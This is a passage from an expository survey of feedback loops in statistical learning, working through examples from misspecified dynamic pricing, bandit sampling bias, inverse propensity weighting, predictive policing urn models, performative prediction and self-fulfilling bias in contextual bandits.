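where λ′(p) is the slope of the curve. Take a case in which the true demand is e^(−p/2), so that the best price is 2. The formula then becomes p/2 + 1. A seller who starts at 4.50 moves to 3.25, 2.63, 2.31 and 2.16, and ends at 2.

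The final price is right because the seller's line matches the height and slope of demand at that price, even if it is wrong elsewhere. Per unit of increase, a small price rise earns λ(p) more from the customers who still buy and loses p times the slope of demand from those who no longer do. These two amounts are equal at the best price, and comparing them requires only the height and slope of demand there.

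To ensure that the seller also reaches that point, Besbes and Zeevi require λλ″/(2λ′²), where λ″ measures the demand curve's curvature, to lie between −1 and 1 at every allowed price. This expression is the slope of the seller's T-map, so the requirement is the stability condition for learners who re-estimate from new data only. The expression equals 0 for a straight line and 1/2 for every exponential curve. Logit curves meet the requirement if fewer than three quarters of customers buy at every allowed price.

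With noise, the seller also has to choose a suitable distance δ between its two prices. In a stage of n periods, charging the second price costs the seller revenue proportional to δ²n. A smaller δ makes the seller's estimate of the slope less accurate, and the resulting error costs revenue proportional to 1/δ² in a later stage of similar length. The two losses balance when δ is proportional to n^(−1/4), which makes both proportional to √n. Besbes and Zeevi prove that the regret, meaning the revenue lost compared with a seller who knows the true curve, then grows no faster than √T (log T)² over T periods. Even a seller who knows that demand is a straight line can't guarantee a rate below √T, so using the wrong model increases the guaranteed growth rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

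They also ran simulations with 500 randomly drawn curves of each type. After 1,000 periods, the seller had earned 87% to 95% of the maximum when demand really was a straight line, 89% to 97% when it was exponential, and 80% to 96% when it was logit. The percentage depended on the noise and on how widely the seller varied its prices.

The result fails if the seller's model is too rigid. Suppose the seller with the exponential curve correctly assumes that demand would be 1 at a price of zero, and estimates only the slope of the line. The line can then match the curve's height at the current price but not also its slope. The seller settles where demand is 1/2, at a price of 1.39 instead of 2, and earns 6% less than it could. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, like that of the managers who believed in proportional scores. With other curves the price never settles, and Besbes and Zeevi point out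 that such a seller might wrongly conclude that the market keeps changing.

Old data can also do harm. With the same exponential curve and a starting price of 4.50, Besbes and Zeevi simulated 10,000 periods in which the seller fitted its line to all its past data. The final prices varied less than those of a seller who used only the latest stage, but they clustered around 2.75. Averaging all the data kept forecasts from overshooting in the farmers' market, but here it mixes observations from different parts of a curve, which no single line can fit.

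### How a wrong model makes price and error move together

Besbes and Zeevi's seller faces the same demand curve in every period, so a difference in sales between two prices must come from the prices or from noise. If demand changes with the season or the weather, the seller can't observe the same week at two prices. Nambiar and colleagues study a seller in this situation who records the relevant features but gets their effect on demand wrong.

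Suppose a shop charging price p sells 10 − p scarves a day in cold weeks and 4 − p in mild and warm weeks. The three kinds of week are equally common. The shop records the temperature x as −1 for cold, 0 for mild and 1 for warm, and assumes demand is linear in x. The best-fitting line is 6 − 3x − p, which predicts one scarf a day too few in cold weeks, two too many in mild weeks and one too few in warm weeks.

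The best prices according to this line are 4.50, 3 and 1.50 euros. They also follow the temperature in a straight line, so they are uncorrelated with the prediction error. But suppose the owner never charges less than 2 euros. In warm weeks the price is then half a euro above the best price according to the line, and demand is also higher than the line predicts. The shop now sells 5.5 scarves at 4.50 euros, 1 at 3 euros and 2 at 2 euros. If it regresses sales on price and temperature, it will estimate that each extra euro raises sales by 11 scarves, when each extra euro actually lowers sales by one.

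The example is extreme because the price varies so little independently of the temperature, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a price depends on the features in a way the model cannot represent. This endogeneity arises even though no information is hidden from the shop, which knows every past price, sale and temperature. The shop still can't check whether its prices are correlated with the error, because calculating the error requires the true demand curve.

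### The random price shock algorithm

Nambiar and colleagues solve the problem by having the seller create its own instrumental variable. In every period the seller works out the price that looks best, then adds or subtracts a small amount depending on a coin toss. This random price shock serves the same purpose as head office's lot and the engineers' test signal.

The algorithm estimates the effect of the price, b, from the shocks Δ and the sales d in all periods so far:

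estimate of b = Σ Δd / Σ Δ²

As with the test signal, the parts of sales that the shock did not cause average out, so the ratio approaches b. The seller then subtracts the estimated price effect from its sales and regresses the remainder on the features. The estimated effects of individual features may still be wrong, but the seller needs only their total to set a price.

In the scarf shop, suppose the coin moves the price up or down by 50 cents. Average sales are 2.33 after an increase and 3.33 after a decrease, so the shop correctly estimates that raising the price by one euro reduces sales by one scarf. If it made the same random changes but ran an ordinary regression on the full price, as it did before, it would get −0.37, because part of the full price still follows the weather.

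The shocks reduce revenue, so the algorithm shrinks them over time in proportion to t^(−1/4), where t is the period number. Nambiar and colleagues prove that regret, measured against the best seller who uses a straight-line model, then grows no faster than √T, and that no method can do better. A seller who knew the true effect of the features would earn more than this benchmark in every period, and no shocks can make up the difference. If the shop may charge only certain prices, such as $9.99 or $19.99, or if the features follow a seasonal pattern, the guarantee weakens to T^(2/3). The seller must also know a range in which b lies.

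### Tests of the algorithm

In the *E-Companion to “Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification”*, Nambiar and colleagues vary how wrong the seller's model is. True demand is

1 / (2(x + γ)) + 1 − 0.9p

plus noise, where x is drawn evenly from −1 to 1. The first term bends sharply when γ is close to 1 and is nearly straight when γ is 2. Two sellers both add random shocks to their prices for 5,000 periods. One uses the shocks as an instrument, while the other runs an ordinary regression on the full price. The true price coefficient is −0.90 throughout.

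| γ | Shocks as an instrument | Ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | −0.94 | −0.50 |
| 1.03 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 1.05 | −0.91 | −0.50 |
| 1.10 | −0.92 | −0.53 |
| 1.25 | −0.90 | −0.66 |
| 1.50 | −0.91 | −0.77 |
| 2.00 | −0.90 | −0.86 |

The estimates of −0.50 lie at the edge of the range the sellers were allowed to consider, so the ordinary regression might have done even worse without that limit. At γ = 2, however, sellers using the ordinary regression earned more than those using the instrument, even though their estimated coefficient was slightly less accurate on average. There was so little bias left to remove that the instrument's larger random errors reduced earnings more than the bias did.

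For a more realistic test, Nambiar and colleagues used three years of sales from a chain of department stores. When they applied ordinary regression, prices appeared to have almost no effect on sales, and for one group of products higher prices appeared to increase them. The chain had probably charged more for better products, and the data did not record quality. When they instead used the average price in other districts as an instrument, the estimated effects were all negative and about ten times as large or more. They combined these estimates with a flexible model of the other features and treated the result as the true demand.

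They then simulated 35 weeks of sales for four groups of products. The seller with the instrument earned 7% to 21% more than one who always charged the price that looked best, and 3% to 20% more than one who added shocks but ran an ordinary regression. Both of those sellers underestimated by half or more how strongly customers react to prices. The seller with the instrument earned within 4% of what a seller who knew the simulated demand earned.

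The comparison between the methods is convincing, but the percentages depend on the simulated demand, because no real customer saw any of these prices. If fashion or the economy raised demand in all districts at once, prices in other districts would not be a valid instrument, and the "true" price effects would be biased. Like the algorithm, the simulation also assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises.

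### A service fee as an instrument

A platform such as Uber often can't set the price itself. It sets a fee, and drivers and passengers then settle on a price and a number of rides. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2025) ask in *From Confounding to Learning* how such a platform can learn demand when it sees only these outcomes.

Suppose passengers will pay 20 − Q euros per ride when there are Q rides, and drivers ask for 2 + Q euros. With a fee of 4 euros per ride, the market settles at 7 rides at 13 euros each. If rain raises what passengers will pay by 2 euros, there are 8 rides at 14 euros, and if sunshine lowers it by 2 euros, there are 6 rides at 12 euros. A platform that regresses price on quantity will find that they rise together, because it is measuring how drivers respond to the price, not how passengers do.

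Now the platform raises the fee to 6 euros. In normal weather, the market settles at 6 rides and 14 euros. The price has risen by one euro and the number of rides has fallen by one, which gives the true slope of demand. The platform sets its fee before it knows how demand will turn out, so the fee can serve as an instrument even if the platform chose it using past data. Ai and colleagues remove the part of the fee explained by features the platform can observe, such as the weather forecast, and use the rest as the instrument.

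That remainder has to vary. The platform sees what drivers ask for before it sets the fee, so if supply fluctuates at random, the best fee fluctuates with it and the platform doesn't have to add variation of its own. Regret then grows only like a power of log T. If supply is perfectly steady, the platform has to add random noise to the fee, again in proportion to t to the power −1/4, and regret grows roughly like √T. Ai and colleagues locate the change between these cases at a supply variance of around 1/√T, or 0.001 for a million rounds. Random changes in demand don't help, because they are the disturbance that the instrument has to filter out.

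Passengers may also try to influence the platform, for example by waiting when a fee is high to get a lower one next time. The algorithm discourages this by re-estimating demand only when the amount of data has doubled. This works if passengers are less patient than the platform.

### Rivals who run their tests at the same time

A coin toss is a valid instrument only if it is uncorrelated with everything else that affects demand, which a seller with competitors cannot assume. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, point out that many online sellers use the same repricing software, which may update all its clients' prices on a common schedule. Marketplaces also limit how often sellers can change prices, which encourages them to make changes in batches. Competitors' price tests can therefore coincide even if the competitors have never been in contact.

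Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 3p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Each seller tests prices slightly above and below its current one and sees only its own sales. If the two sellers' tests are independent, each correctly learns that it loses 3 sales for every euro it adds to its price. Both then end up charging 2 euros, the Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own price.

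If both always test the high price at the same time, a seller loses 3 sales per euro because of its own increase and gains one because of the rival's. It measures a loss of only 2 and concludes that customers are less sensitive to its price than they are. In general, let A be the amount by which the rival's test price tends to rise when the seller's own test price rises by one euro. The seller then measures a slope of −3 + A, and the prices settle at

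10 / (5 − A)

With perfectly synchronised tests, A is 1 and both sellers charge 2.50 euros, the price they would choose as a cartel. Each earns 12.50 euros instead of 12, at the customers' expense. Either could earn about 13 euros by cutting its price to 2.08 while the other stayed at 2.50, but neither seller learns this because the tests are biased.

Economists have long called such an outcome a conjectural variations equilibrium. Each seller sets its price as if rivals would respond to any change by adjusting their own prices in fixed proportion. The traditional objection was that nobody could explain where sellers got these beliefs about their rivals. Light and Wang's sellers don't hold any and may not even know that they have rivals, but they price as if they held such beliefs because their regressions omit a variable.

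Light and Wang prove that prices converge to this equilibrium for fairly general demand curves if customers react strongly enough to a seller's own price compared with its rivals' prices and demand isn't too curved. The average squared distance from the final prices shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The proof assumes that all sellers follow the same kind of procedure. Earlier work on pricing algorithms that reach prices above the competitive level relied largely on simulations. Light and Wang count a 2021 paper by Hansen, Misra and Pai as part of that work.

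Sellers who see all their rivals' prices can include them in the regression, and the bias disappears. So it does if every seller randomises independently. Seeing only some of the prices is less predictable. Suppose two small shops and a large chain test prices with equal variance. The tests of the two shops have a correlation of 0.2, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with those of the chain. If a shop includes the chain's price but not the other shop's, the relevant A is

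(0.2 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) = −0.57

All the tests tend to move together, but once the regression accounts for the chain, the other shop's price tends to be low when the first shop's is high. The first shop now overestimates how many customers it loses by raising its price, and prices can settle below the Nash equilibrium.

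## Loops that need no error in the reward: selective sampling, policing and performative prediction, 2001 to 2026

The sellers recorded their sales correctly but went wrong because they fitted a poor model or left out a competitor. Even a simple average of correct observations can mislead a learner that chooses what to observe next.

Suppose a newcomer to a town wants to know how good a restaurant is. Each meal there is worth 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the true average is 0.5. The newcomer goes back once if the first meal is good and never if it is bad.

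| Meals | Probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1/2 | 0 |
| Good, then bad | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Good, then good | 1/4 | 1 |

The expected final average is 0.5/4 + 1/4 = 0.375, although the newcomer judges every meal correctly and the cooking never changes. The newcomer returns only after a good first meal, so a second meal can lower an average of 1, to 0.75 in expectation, but can never raise an average of 0.

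If a thousand newcomers recorded all their meals on one list, it would contain about 1,500 meals, half of them good, which is the correct share. The average of their thousand separate opinions is only 0.375, because a person with one bad meal counts as much as a person with two good ones.

Someone who avoids whatever turned out badly will collect too few observations of risky or unfamiliar options, and so will go on underrating them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. They offered it as another explanation for why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change, which researchers usually put down to character or culture.

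Denrell's later paper *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) extends the argument to learners who choose a disappointing option less often rather than dropping it. The paper cites laboratory experiments on risk taking, field data on company executives, and research on why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. It also mentions online reviews, where a bad review takes longer to correct than a good one because customers avoid poorly reviewed products and review only what they buy.

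### When the bias is negative and when it is positive

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that the same downward bias occurs with most of the usual bandit algorithms. Their theorem has two conditions. First, if the learner would choose an option at one average, it must also choose it at any higher average, all else being equal. Second, when the learner doesn't choose an option, that option's past results must not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the expected value of each option's average at a fixed time is at or below the option's true value. The two are equal only if the option's own results don't influence how often the learner tries it.

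They also give a small case with an exact formula. A learner tries two options once each and then tries the better one again, taking option 1 if they tie. If the options pay 1 with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, and otherwise 0, the bias of the average for option 1 is

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

In the newcomer's restaurant example, μ₁ is 0.5 and a rival restaurant always serves a good meal. The formula then gives 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125.

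The learner can underestimate good options too. Nie and colleagues simulated 500 rounds with three options. When the learner always chose the option with the highest average so far, the best option's average stayed too low, because in some runs the learner permanently stopped choosing it after a few poor results. The best option's bias soon disappeared under an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried options.

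Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that covers all such cases. Let N be the number of times the learner tries an option, S the sum of its payoffs, and μ its true value. Each try adds μ to the sum on average, whatever made the learner decide on it, so E[S] = μE[N]. This is why the newcomers' joint list was right. The learner's average is m = S/N, which means that E[mN] = μE[N]. Subtracting E[m]E[N] from both sides and dividing by E[N] gives

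E[m] − μ = −Cov(m, N) / E[N]

The average is too low if good results lead to more tries. For the restaurant, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of meals is 1.5, so the bias is again −0.125.

The average is too high if good results lead to fewer tries. Suppose the newcomer keeps going to the restaurant until the first good meal and then stops. The expected average is then 0.69, because a good first meal leaves the average at 1, while a bad one leads to more visits, which can raise it.

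Picking a winner also creates a positive bias. If ten options are all worth 0 and a learner tries each once, with noise of standard deviation 1, the best-looking option will seem to be worth 1.54 on average. The well-known algorithm lil'UCB chooses when to stop sampling and then reports the best option. Shin and colleagues prove that the average it reports for that option is always biased upward.

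They call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners. The two results don't conflict, because Nie and colleagues studied an option and a time that were both fixed in advance. But a company that runs a bandit algorithm on its advertisements usually wants to know how good the winning advertisement is, and the company would be wrong to assume that the winner's recorded average is a cautious estimate.

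### Inverse propensity weighting

If the learner chooses at random and knows the probabilities, it can remove the bias from adaptive sampling. Let e be the probability, given everything that has happened so far, that it chooses a certain option in the current round. This probability is called the propensity. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) divides each payoff Y from that option by e, counts the rounds with other choices as 0, and averages over all rounds. In each round the expected entry is

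e × (μ/e) + (1 − e) × 0 = μ

so the average is right however the learner arrived at e.

Weighting can't help the newcomer who never returns after a bad meal, because there is no second meal to weight. Suppose the newcomer returns with probability 10% after a bad meal and 90% after a good one. The expected ordinary average is then 0.40. With weighting, a second meal after a bad first one counts ten times. If that second meal is good, the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, even though no meal is worth more than 1. If it is bad or the newcomer stays away, the estimate is 0. Across all cases, including those where the first meal is good, the expected weighted estimate is exactly 0.5.

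The rare large values make the estimate very imprecise. The variance of the weighted entry for the second meal is 0.5/e − 0.25, which is 0.31 if the newcomer returns with probability 90%, 4.75 at 10%, and 49.75 at 1%. As a learner becomes more certain which option is best, it lets e approach zero for the others, and the variance grows without limit.

Imprecision would be less of a problem if researchers could at least say how large it is. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show why the usual confidence intervals fail. In their example, a trial compares two treatments that work equally well. For the first half of the trial, patients get either treatment with probability 50%. After that, 90% of patients get the one that looks better. The ordinary average for a treatment is too low, as Nie and colleagues would predict.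 The weighted average is right in expectation, but its spread depends on luck. With T patients and outcomes of variance 1, the entries for a treatment contribute a variance of

(1 + 1/(2e)) / T

where e is its propensity in the second half. This is 1.56/T if the treatment happened to win the first half and 6/T if it lost. Over many trials, the estimates are a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, with more extreme values than the normal curve that standard confidence intervals assume.

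Hadad and colleagues restore the normal curve by giving less weight to entries with a high variance. In the simplest version, they multiply each entry by the square root of its propensity, e, and divide by the sum of these weights. An entry's variance is proportional to 1/e, so every weighted entry contributes the same amount of variance, whichever treatment won the first half. They also subtract a prediction of the outcome, based only on earlier patients, to reduce noise. The new weights bring back a little bias, but it disappears as the trial grows.

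They tested this in simulations with three options and up to 100,000 rounds. Confidence intervals based on their weights contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals around the ordinary average were far too narrow when the options were nearly or exactly equal. But the ordinary average was often closer to the true value than the weighted estimate, particularly when the options differed a lot, because its bias was smaller than the noise that weighting adds.

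The method also requires that the probability of choosing each option (its propensity) fall no faster than t to the power −α for some α below 1, where t is the number of the round. Algorithms with the lowest possible regret try bad options less often than this. A company that wants reliable estimates of every option after the experiment therefore has to give up some earnings during it.

More recent work still looks for ways around the unstable variance. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) estimates how much better a policy is than a randomised baseline, instead of the policy's own value, partly because the comparison keeps the variance steadier. Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2026), in *Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data*, look at differences between whole distributions of outcomes. In one simulation, a learner explored for 15 rounds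 and then gave the apparent winner to nearly everyone for the rest of the 700 rounds. Over 500 runs with no difference between the treatments, a standard test did not behave as it should, even though all the propensities were known.

### One algorithm, two final policies

Hadad and colleagues study options whose values don't depend on the situation. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, study learners that take the situation into account but use a wrong model. They found that such a learner may learn very different policies in different runs of the same experiment.

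In their example, the situation x is either −4 or 1, with equal probability. Option A has an average reward of 1/2 in both situations, and option B has 1/12. The learner uses LinUCB, a popular algorithm that combines a linear model with the UCB bonus. It models each option's reward as a slope times x, with no constant term, so it can't represent a reward that is the same in both situations. With probability 99%, the learner takes the option that looks better in the current situation, and otherwise it takes the other one.

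If an option pays r and a share p of its observations comes from x = −4, least squares gives the slope

r(1 − 5p) / (1 + 15p)

This is positive if the learner has used the option mostly at x = 1 and negative if it has used it mostly at x = −4. Once there is enough data for the UCB bonus to be negligible, two outcomes are possible:

| | A mostly at −4, B mostly at 1 | B mostly at −4, A mostly at 1 |
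|---|---|---|
| Slope of A | −0.12 | 0.41 |
| Slope of B | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Predicted rewards at x = −4 | A 0.50, B −0.28 | A −1.65, B 0.08 |
| Predicted rewards at x = 1 | A −0.12, B 0.07 | A 0.41, B −0.02 |

In both columns, the predictions lead the learner to make the choices that produced them, so these are two fixed points of the same T-map. In both, the learner earns 0.29 per round, the same as it would by tossing a coin. Always choosing A would earn 0.50. The learner tries each option in each situation repeatedly, but the 1% of observations that contradict its model have little effect on the fitted line.

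Guo and Xu ran this experiment 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each, and each run ended in one of the two outcomes, depending on early luck. They also mention cases where the policy oscillates.

Weighting by inverse propensities still restores the equal balance of the two situations, so the weighted slope of A approaches −0.09 in every run, which is the best-fitting slope when both situations are equally common. But the variance depends on where the run ended up, and the estimates from all runs together again form a mixture instead of a normal curve. Earlier work had attributed such failures to weights that grow without limit, but here no weight exceeds 100.

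Guo and Xu prove that the problem disappears if the choice probabilities converge, and they describe two kinds of policy for which this happens. One uses only an average for each option, whatever the situation. The other raises an option's probability smoothly with its predicted reward, instead of switching abruptly to whichever option is slightly ahead, and keeps every probability at or above a fixed minimum. If the rule is smooth enough, a small change in the estimates changes the next data only slightly, and the loop has a single fixed point.

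A stable policy can be a poor one. Even if the learner chose at random, which is the smoothest possible rule, the fitted lines would wrongly favour B at x = 1. A learner that ignored the situation would soon find that A is better and earn close to 0.50.

### Patrols that confirm themselves

Police forces that send patrols where they have recorded crime face a similar loop. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn of red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Every morning the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

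Suppose a day's patrol discovers a crime with probability 0.11 in district A and 0.10 in district B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which would give A 52.4% of them and B 47.6%. Instead, A gets all the patrols in the long run.

Let p be the share of red balls in the urn. Each day the police add, on average, 0.11p red balls and 0.10(1 − p) black ones, so the ratio of red to black among the new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio in the urn. If the urn starts half red, 52.4% of the new balls are red, which is the right share. But once the urn itself is 52.4% red, 54.8% of the new balls are red, and the share keeps rising toward 100%. District A's higher crime rate counts once when it leads to more discoveries per patrol, and again every time those discoveries lead to more patrols.

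When the two rates are this close, the drift is extremely slow. Leaving chance aside, the number of red balls in an evenly filled urn would have to grow about 31 billion times over before district A got 90% of the patrols. On any realistic timescale, the starting records and early luck matter much more. Suppose both districts have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A's share of patrols stays close to 62%, and the officer will never find anything that shows the crime rates are equal.

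Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. If reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the share for A in this example settles at 53.6%, compared with the correct 52.4%. But if people in one district are less willing to call the police, the reports are biased as well.

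### Counting fewer of the expected discoveries

The police can correct the loop by counting each discovery with a probability of one minus its district's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A, they count 10% of the discoveries there and 90% of those in B.

The expected number of new balls per day is then

red: p × 0.11 × (1 − p)

black: (1 − p) × 0.10 × p

Both expressions contain the factor p(1 − p), so the ratio of new red balls to new black ones is 0.11 to 0.10 however patrols are currently divided. As these balls accumulate, the urn approaches the same ratio, and A's share of the patrols approaches 52.4%.

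This is inverse propensity weighting in another form. Weighting would count a discovery in A 1/p times and one in B 1/(1 − p) times. Multiplying both weights by p(1 − p) gives 1 − p and p, the probabilities above. No discovery counts more than once, so a single record can't upset the estimate as the newcomer's second meal did. But the police throw away information. If 99% of patrols go to one district and the crime rates are similar, the police count only about 2% of discoveries, so a very lopsided division takes a long time to correct.

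The method also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they stop and search people more readily in one district, the records themselves are biased, and no choice of which ones to count will correct that bias.

### What came from Oakland and what came from a computer

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for a 2016 study. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the district with the most records, 379 in the next, and 7 in a third that the researchers picked at random. These counts set the starting number of balls. For the true crime rates, the researchers used estimates of daily drug use based on public-health surveys: 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36, respectively.

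The patrols and discoveries were simulated in runs of 1,000 days. Every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, so old records lost influence. When the police counted all discoveries, every patrol eventually went to the first district. Proportional patrolling would have sent 56.7% of patrols there in the comparison with the second district and 61.0% in the comparison with the third. With the correction, the simulated shares approached these values.

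They did the same with a version of PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other American cities used to plan patrols. PredPol predicts from past incidents alone, and treats each crime like an earthquake that makes others nearby more likely for a while. In 300 simulated years, its division of patrols varied widely from run to run. When Ensign and colleagues changed only the program's input, filtering it as they had for the urn, the division fluctuated around the correct one, though still with a lot of noise.

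None of this shows that a feedback loop took place in Oakland. The evidence is that the first district had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the third but, by the survey estimates, only 1.6 times as much drug use. Past patrols may well explain part of this gap, but errors in the estimates might too, as might the difference between using drugs at home and selling them in the street. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but this doesn't settle whether the program's own earlier predictions were the cause. To find out, a city would have to send some patrols to places chosen at random and compare what they found with what the other patrols found.

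### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Just as a lender learns about repayment only from the people it lends to, a parole board learns about reoffending only from the prisoners it releases, as Ensign and colleagues point out. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because the decision determines which cases get a label, or observed outcome.

Reweighting can fail even if every group has some chance of being accepted, because decision-makers often act on information that isn't in the records, which combines selection with confounding. If an employer hires applicants without a degree only when they make an excellent impression in the interview, those hires may do better than the rejected applicants would have. Weighting by the share hired from this group would then overestimate how well the group as a whole would do.

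### Predictions that change the population

In the examples so far, the learner's choices affect only what it sees. The restaurant cooks equally well whether or not the newcomer returns, and patrols in the urn model don't deter crime. In performative prediction, the learner's model also changes the population. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the problem and developed its first general theory in 2020.

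Take an institute that publishes a forecast θ of the share of a bank's customers who will withdraw their savings this month. The forecast worries people, so the share who actually do so is

q = 0.2 + 0.5θ

If the institute starts with a forecast of 0 and then always publishes the latest share, its forecasts rise towards 40%, just as the traders' price forecasts rose towards 2. At 40% the forecast is correct, so the institute has no reason to change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it brings about and is therefore a fixed point of retraining.

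They call a model performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error once the population has responded to it. This may be a different model. Suppose the institute measures its error by the average squared difference between the forecast and what each customer does, with 1 for a withdrawal and 0 otherwise. The error is

q(1 − q) + (q − θ)² = 0.2 + 0.1θ

The average squared error is 0.24 at the stable forecast of 40% and reaches its minimum, 0.20, at a forecast of 0. A forecast of 0 is wrong, since 20% of customers will still withdraw, but it leads fewer of them to withdraw than the stable forecast does, and customers are easier to predict when more of them do the same thing. The institute would never discover this by retraining, because each time it would see that its forecast had been too low and raise it.

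The optimal forecast here is the one with the smallest error, whether or not the result is good for anyone. If 30% of customers would withdraw their money without a forecast, instead of 20%, the error would be 0.3 − 0.1θ. The optimal forecast would then be 100%, which would lead 80% of customers to withdraw.

Whether retraining converges depends on how strongly the population reacts. Perdomo and colleagues express their condition with three numbers. The sensitivity ε is the most that the distribution of the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The loss, which is the error the learner minimises, must have a curvature of at least γ, so that it rises clearly on both sides of its minimum. And β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

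ε < γ/β

The reason is that a change of one unit in the model shifts the data by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most βε, and because the curvature is at least γ, the minimum moves by at most βε/γ. If βε/γ is less than 1, each round of retraining makes a smaller change than the one before. For half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is that ε is below 1. The bank example meets it, with ε equal to 0.5.

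A stronger reaction can make each forecast overshoot by more than the last, as happened to the farmers who used only their latest harvest. Averaging all the data could still bring such a learner to the fixed point, because Perdomo and colleagues' condition applies to learners who retrain only on new data.

They also show that stable and optimal models can't be far apart if the population reacts only weakly and the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the data. To find the optimal model, a learner has to know how people respond to models it isn't currently using. The institute could learn this by publishing different forecasts in different towns, as long as people in one town don't hear the forecasts published in another.

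Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, criticise much of this research for focusing on how to train an accurate algorithm when its subjects respond to it, with little attention to whether the response leaves them better or worse off. They describe a model of hiring in which applicants' behaviour depends on how they expect the employer to judge them. The model can have several equilibria, and the best algorithm depends on which one the employer and applicants are in. Hiding applicants' group membership from the employer can benefit both sides, harm both, or help one at the expense of the other.

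## Self-fulfilling bias in the i.i.d. case, 2021 to 2023

Lenders and police forces can go wrong even with accurate records, because they see only the cases they picked. In *Self-fulfilling Bandits*, Li, Luo and Zhang study a learner whose observed rewards contain an error and whose choices determine which rewards it sees. The setting is the contextual bandit, so the feedback occurs only through the selection of data.

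Their example is a website that chooses a banner for each visitor. When consumers are in a confident mood, they click more, and a larger share of visitors are older. The website records age but not mood, so a regression of clicks on age attributes some of mood's effect to age, which is an ordinary case of endogeneity. But the website also uses this regression to decide who sees which banner, and that determines whose clicks go into the next regression.

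### A safe option and a risky one

Let v be the visitor's age on a scale from 0 to 1. The safe option is worth c at every age, and the learner knows c. The risky option is worth αv, and the learner has to estimate α, which is positive. The observed reward for either option also contains an error ε, which is correlated with v.

A learner that knew α would choose the risky option for every visitor with αv > c, or equivalently v > c/α. A learner with an estimate α̂ uses the cutoff c/α̂. Only rounds with the risky option provide information about α, so the learner runs OLS on those rounds and leaves its estimate unchanged after choosing the safe option.

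Suppose the estimate eventually settles at some value α̂. From then on, all new data on the risky option come from visitors above c/α̂, so OLS gives

α̂ = α + Cov(v, ε | v > c/α̂) / Var(v | v > c/α̂)

The last term is the usual formula for static bias, but with the covariance and variance computed only over visitors above the cutoff. The estimate appears on both sides because it sets the cutoff, which selects the visitors whose rewards produce the estimate. The right-hand side is the learner's T-map, and the long-run estimate is one of its fixed points. Li and colleagues define the self-fulfilling bias as the total bias at the fixed point minus the static bias that OLS would have with data from all visitors.

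### One website, three possible estimates

In their numerical example, c is 1, α is 15, and v is spread evenly between 0 and 1. OLS on all visitors gives 17, a static bias of 2. The average error follows a cubic curve in v, whose coefficients Li and colleagues chose so that the T-map becomes

T(α̂) = 17 − 80/α̂ + 100/α̂²

| Current estimate | Cutoff | Visitors who get the risky option | Estimate from the resulting data |
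|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.06 | 94% | 12.6 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 93% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 90% | 10 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 83% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 80% | 5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 2 |

The fixed points are 2, 5 and 10. The true value, 15, is not among them, so a learner that started there would soon drift away.

This happens because the average error rises and then falls with v. It climbs from −14.3 for the youngest visitors to 4.8 at a v of about 0.4, then drops below zero. In OLS on all visitors, the rise and fall nearly cancel. A learner that stops showing the risky option to the youngest visitors loses some of the data in which the error rises, so the remaining data make the option look less valuable than it is. The learner then raises the cutoff and loses more of those data. At an estimate of 2, it shows the risky option only to the older half of the visitors. Among them, the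 true reward rises by 15 per unit of v while the average error falls by 13, so OLS gives an estimate of 2 again.

Li and colleagues simulated 500 runs of a learner that always chose the option with the higher estimated reward. Most runs ended with an estimate near 2 or 10, because a learner that uses all its past data can settle only where the slope of the T-map is below 1. The slope is −5 at 2 and 0.6 at 10. At 5 it is 1.6, so any small error near 5 grows, as the rows for 4 and 6 show.

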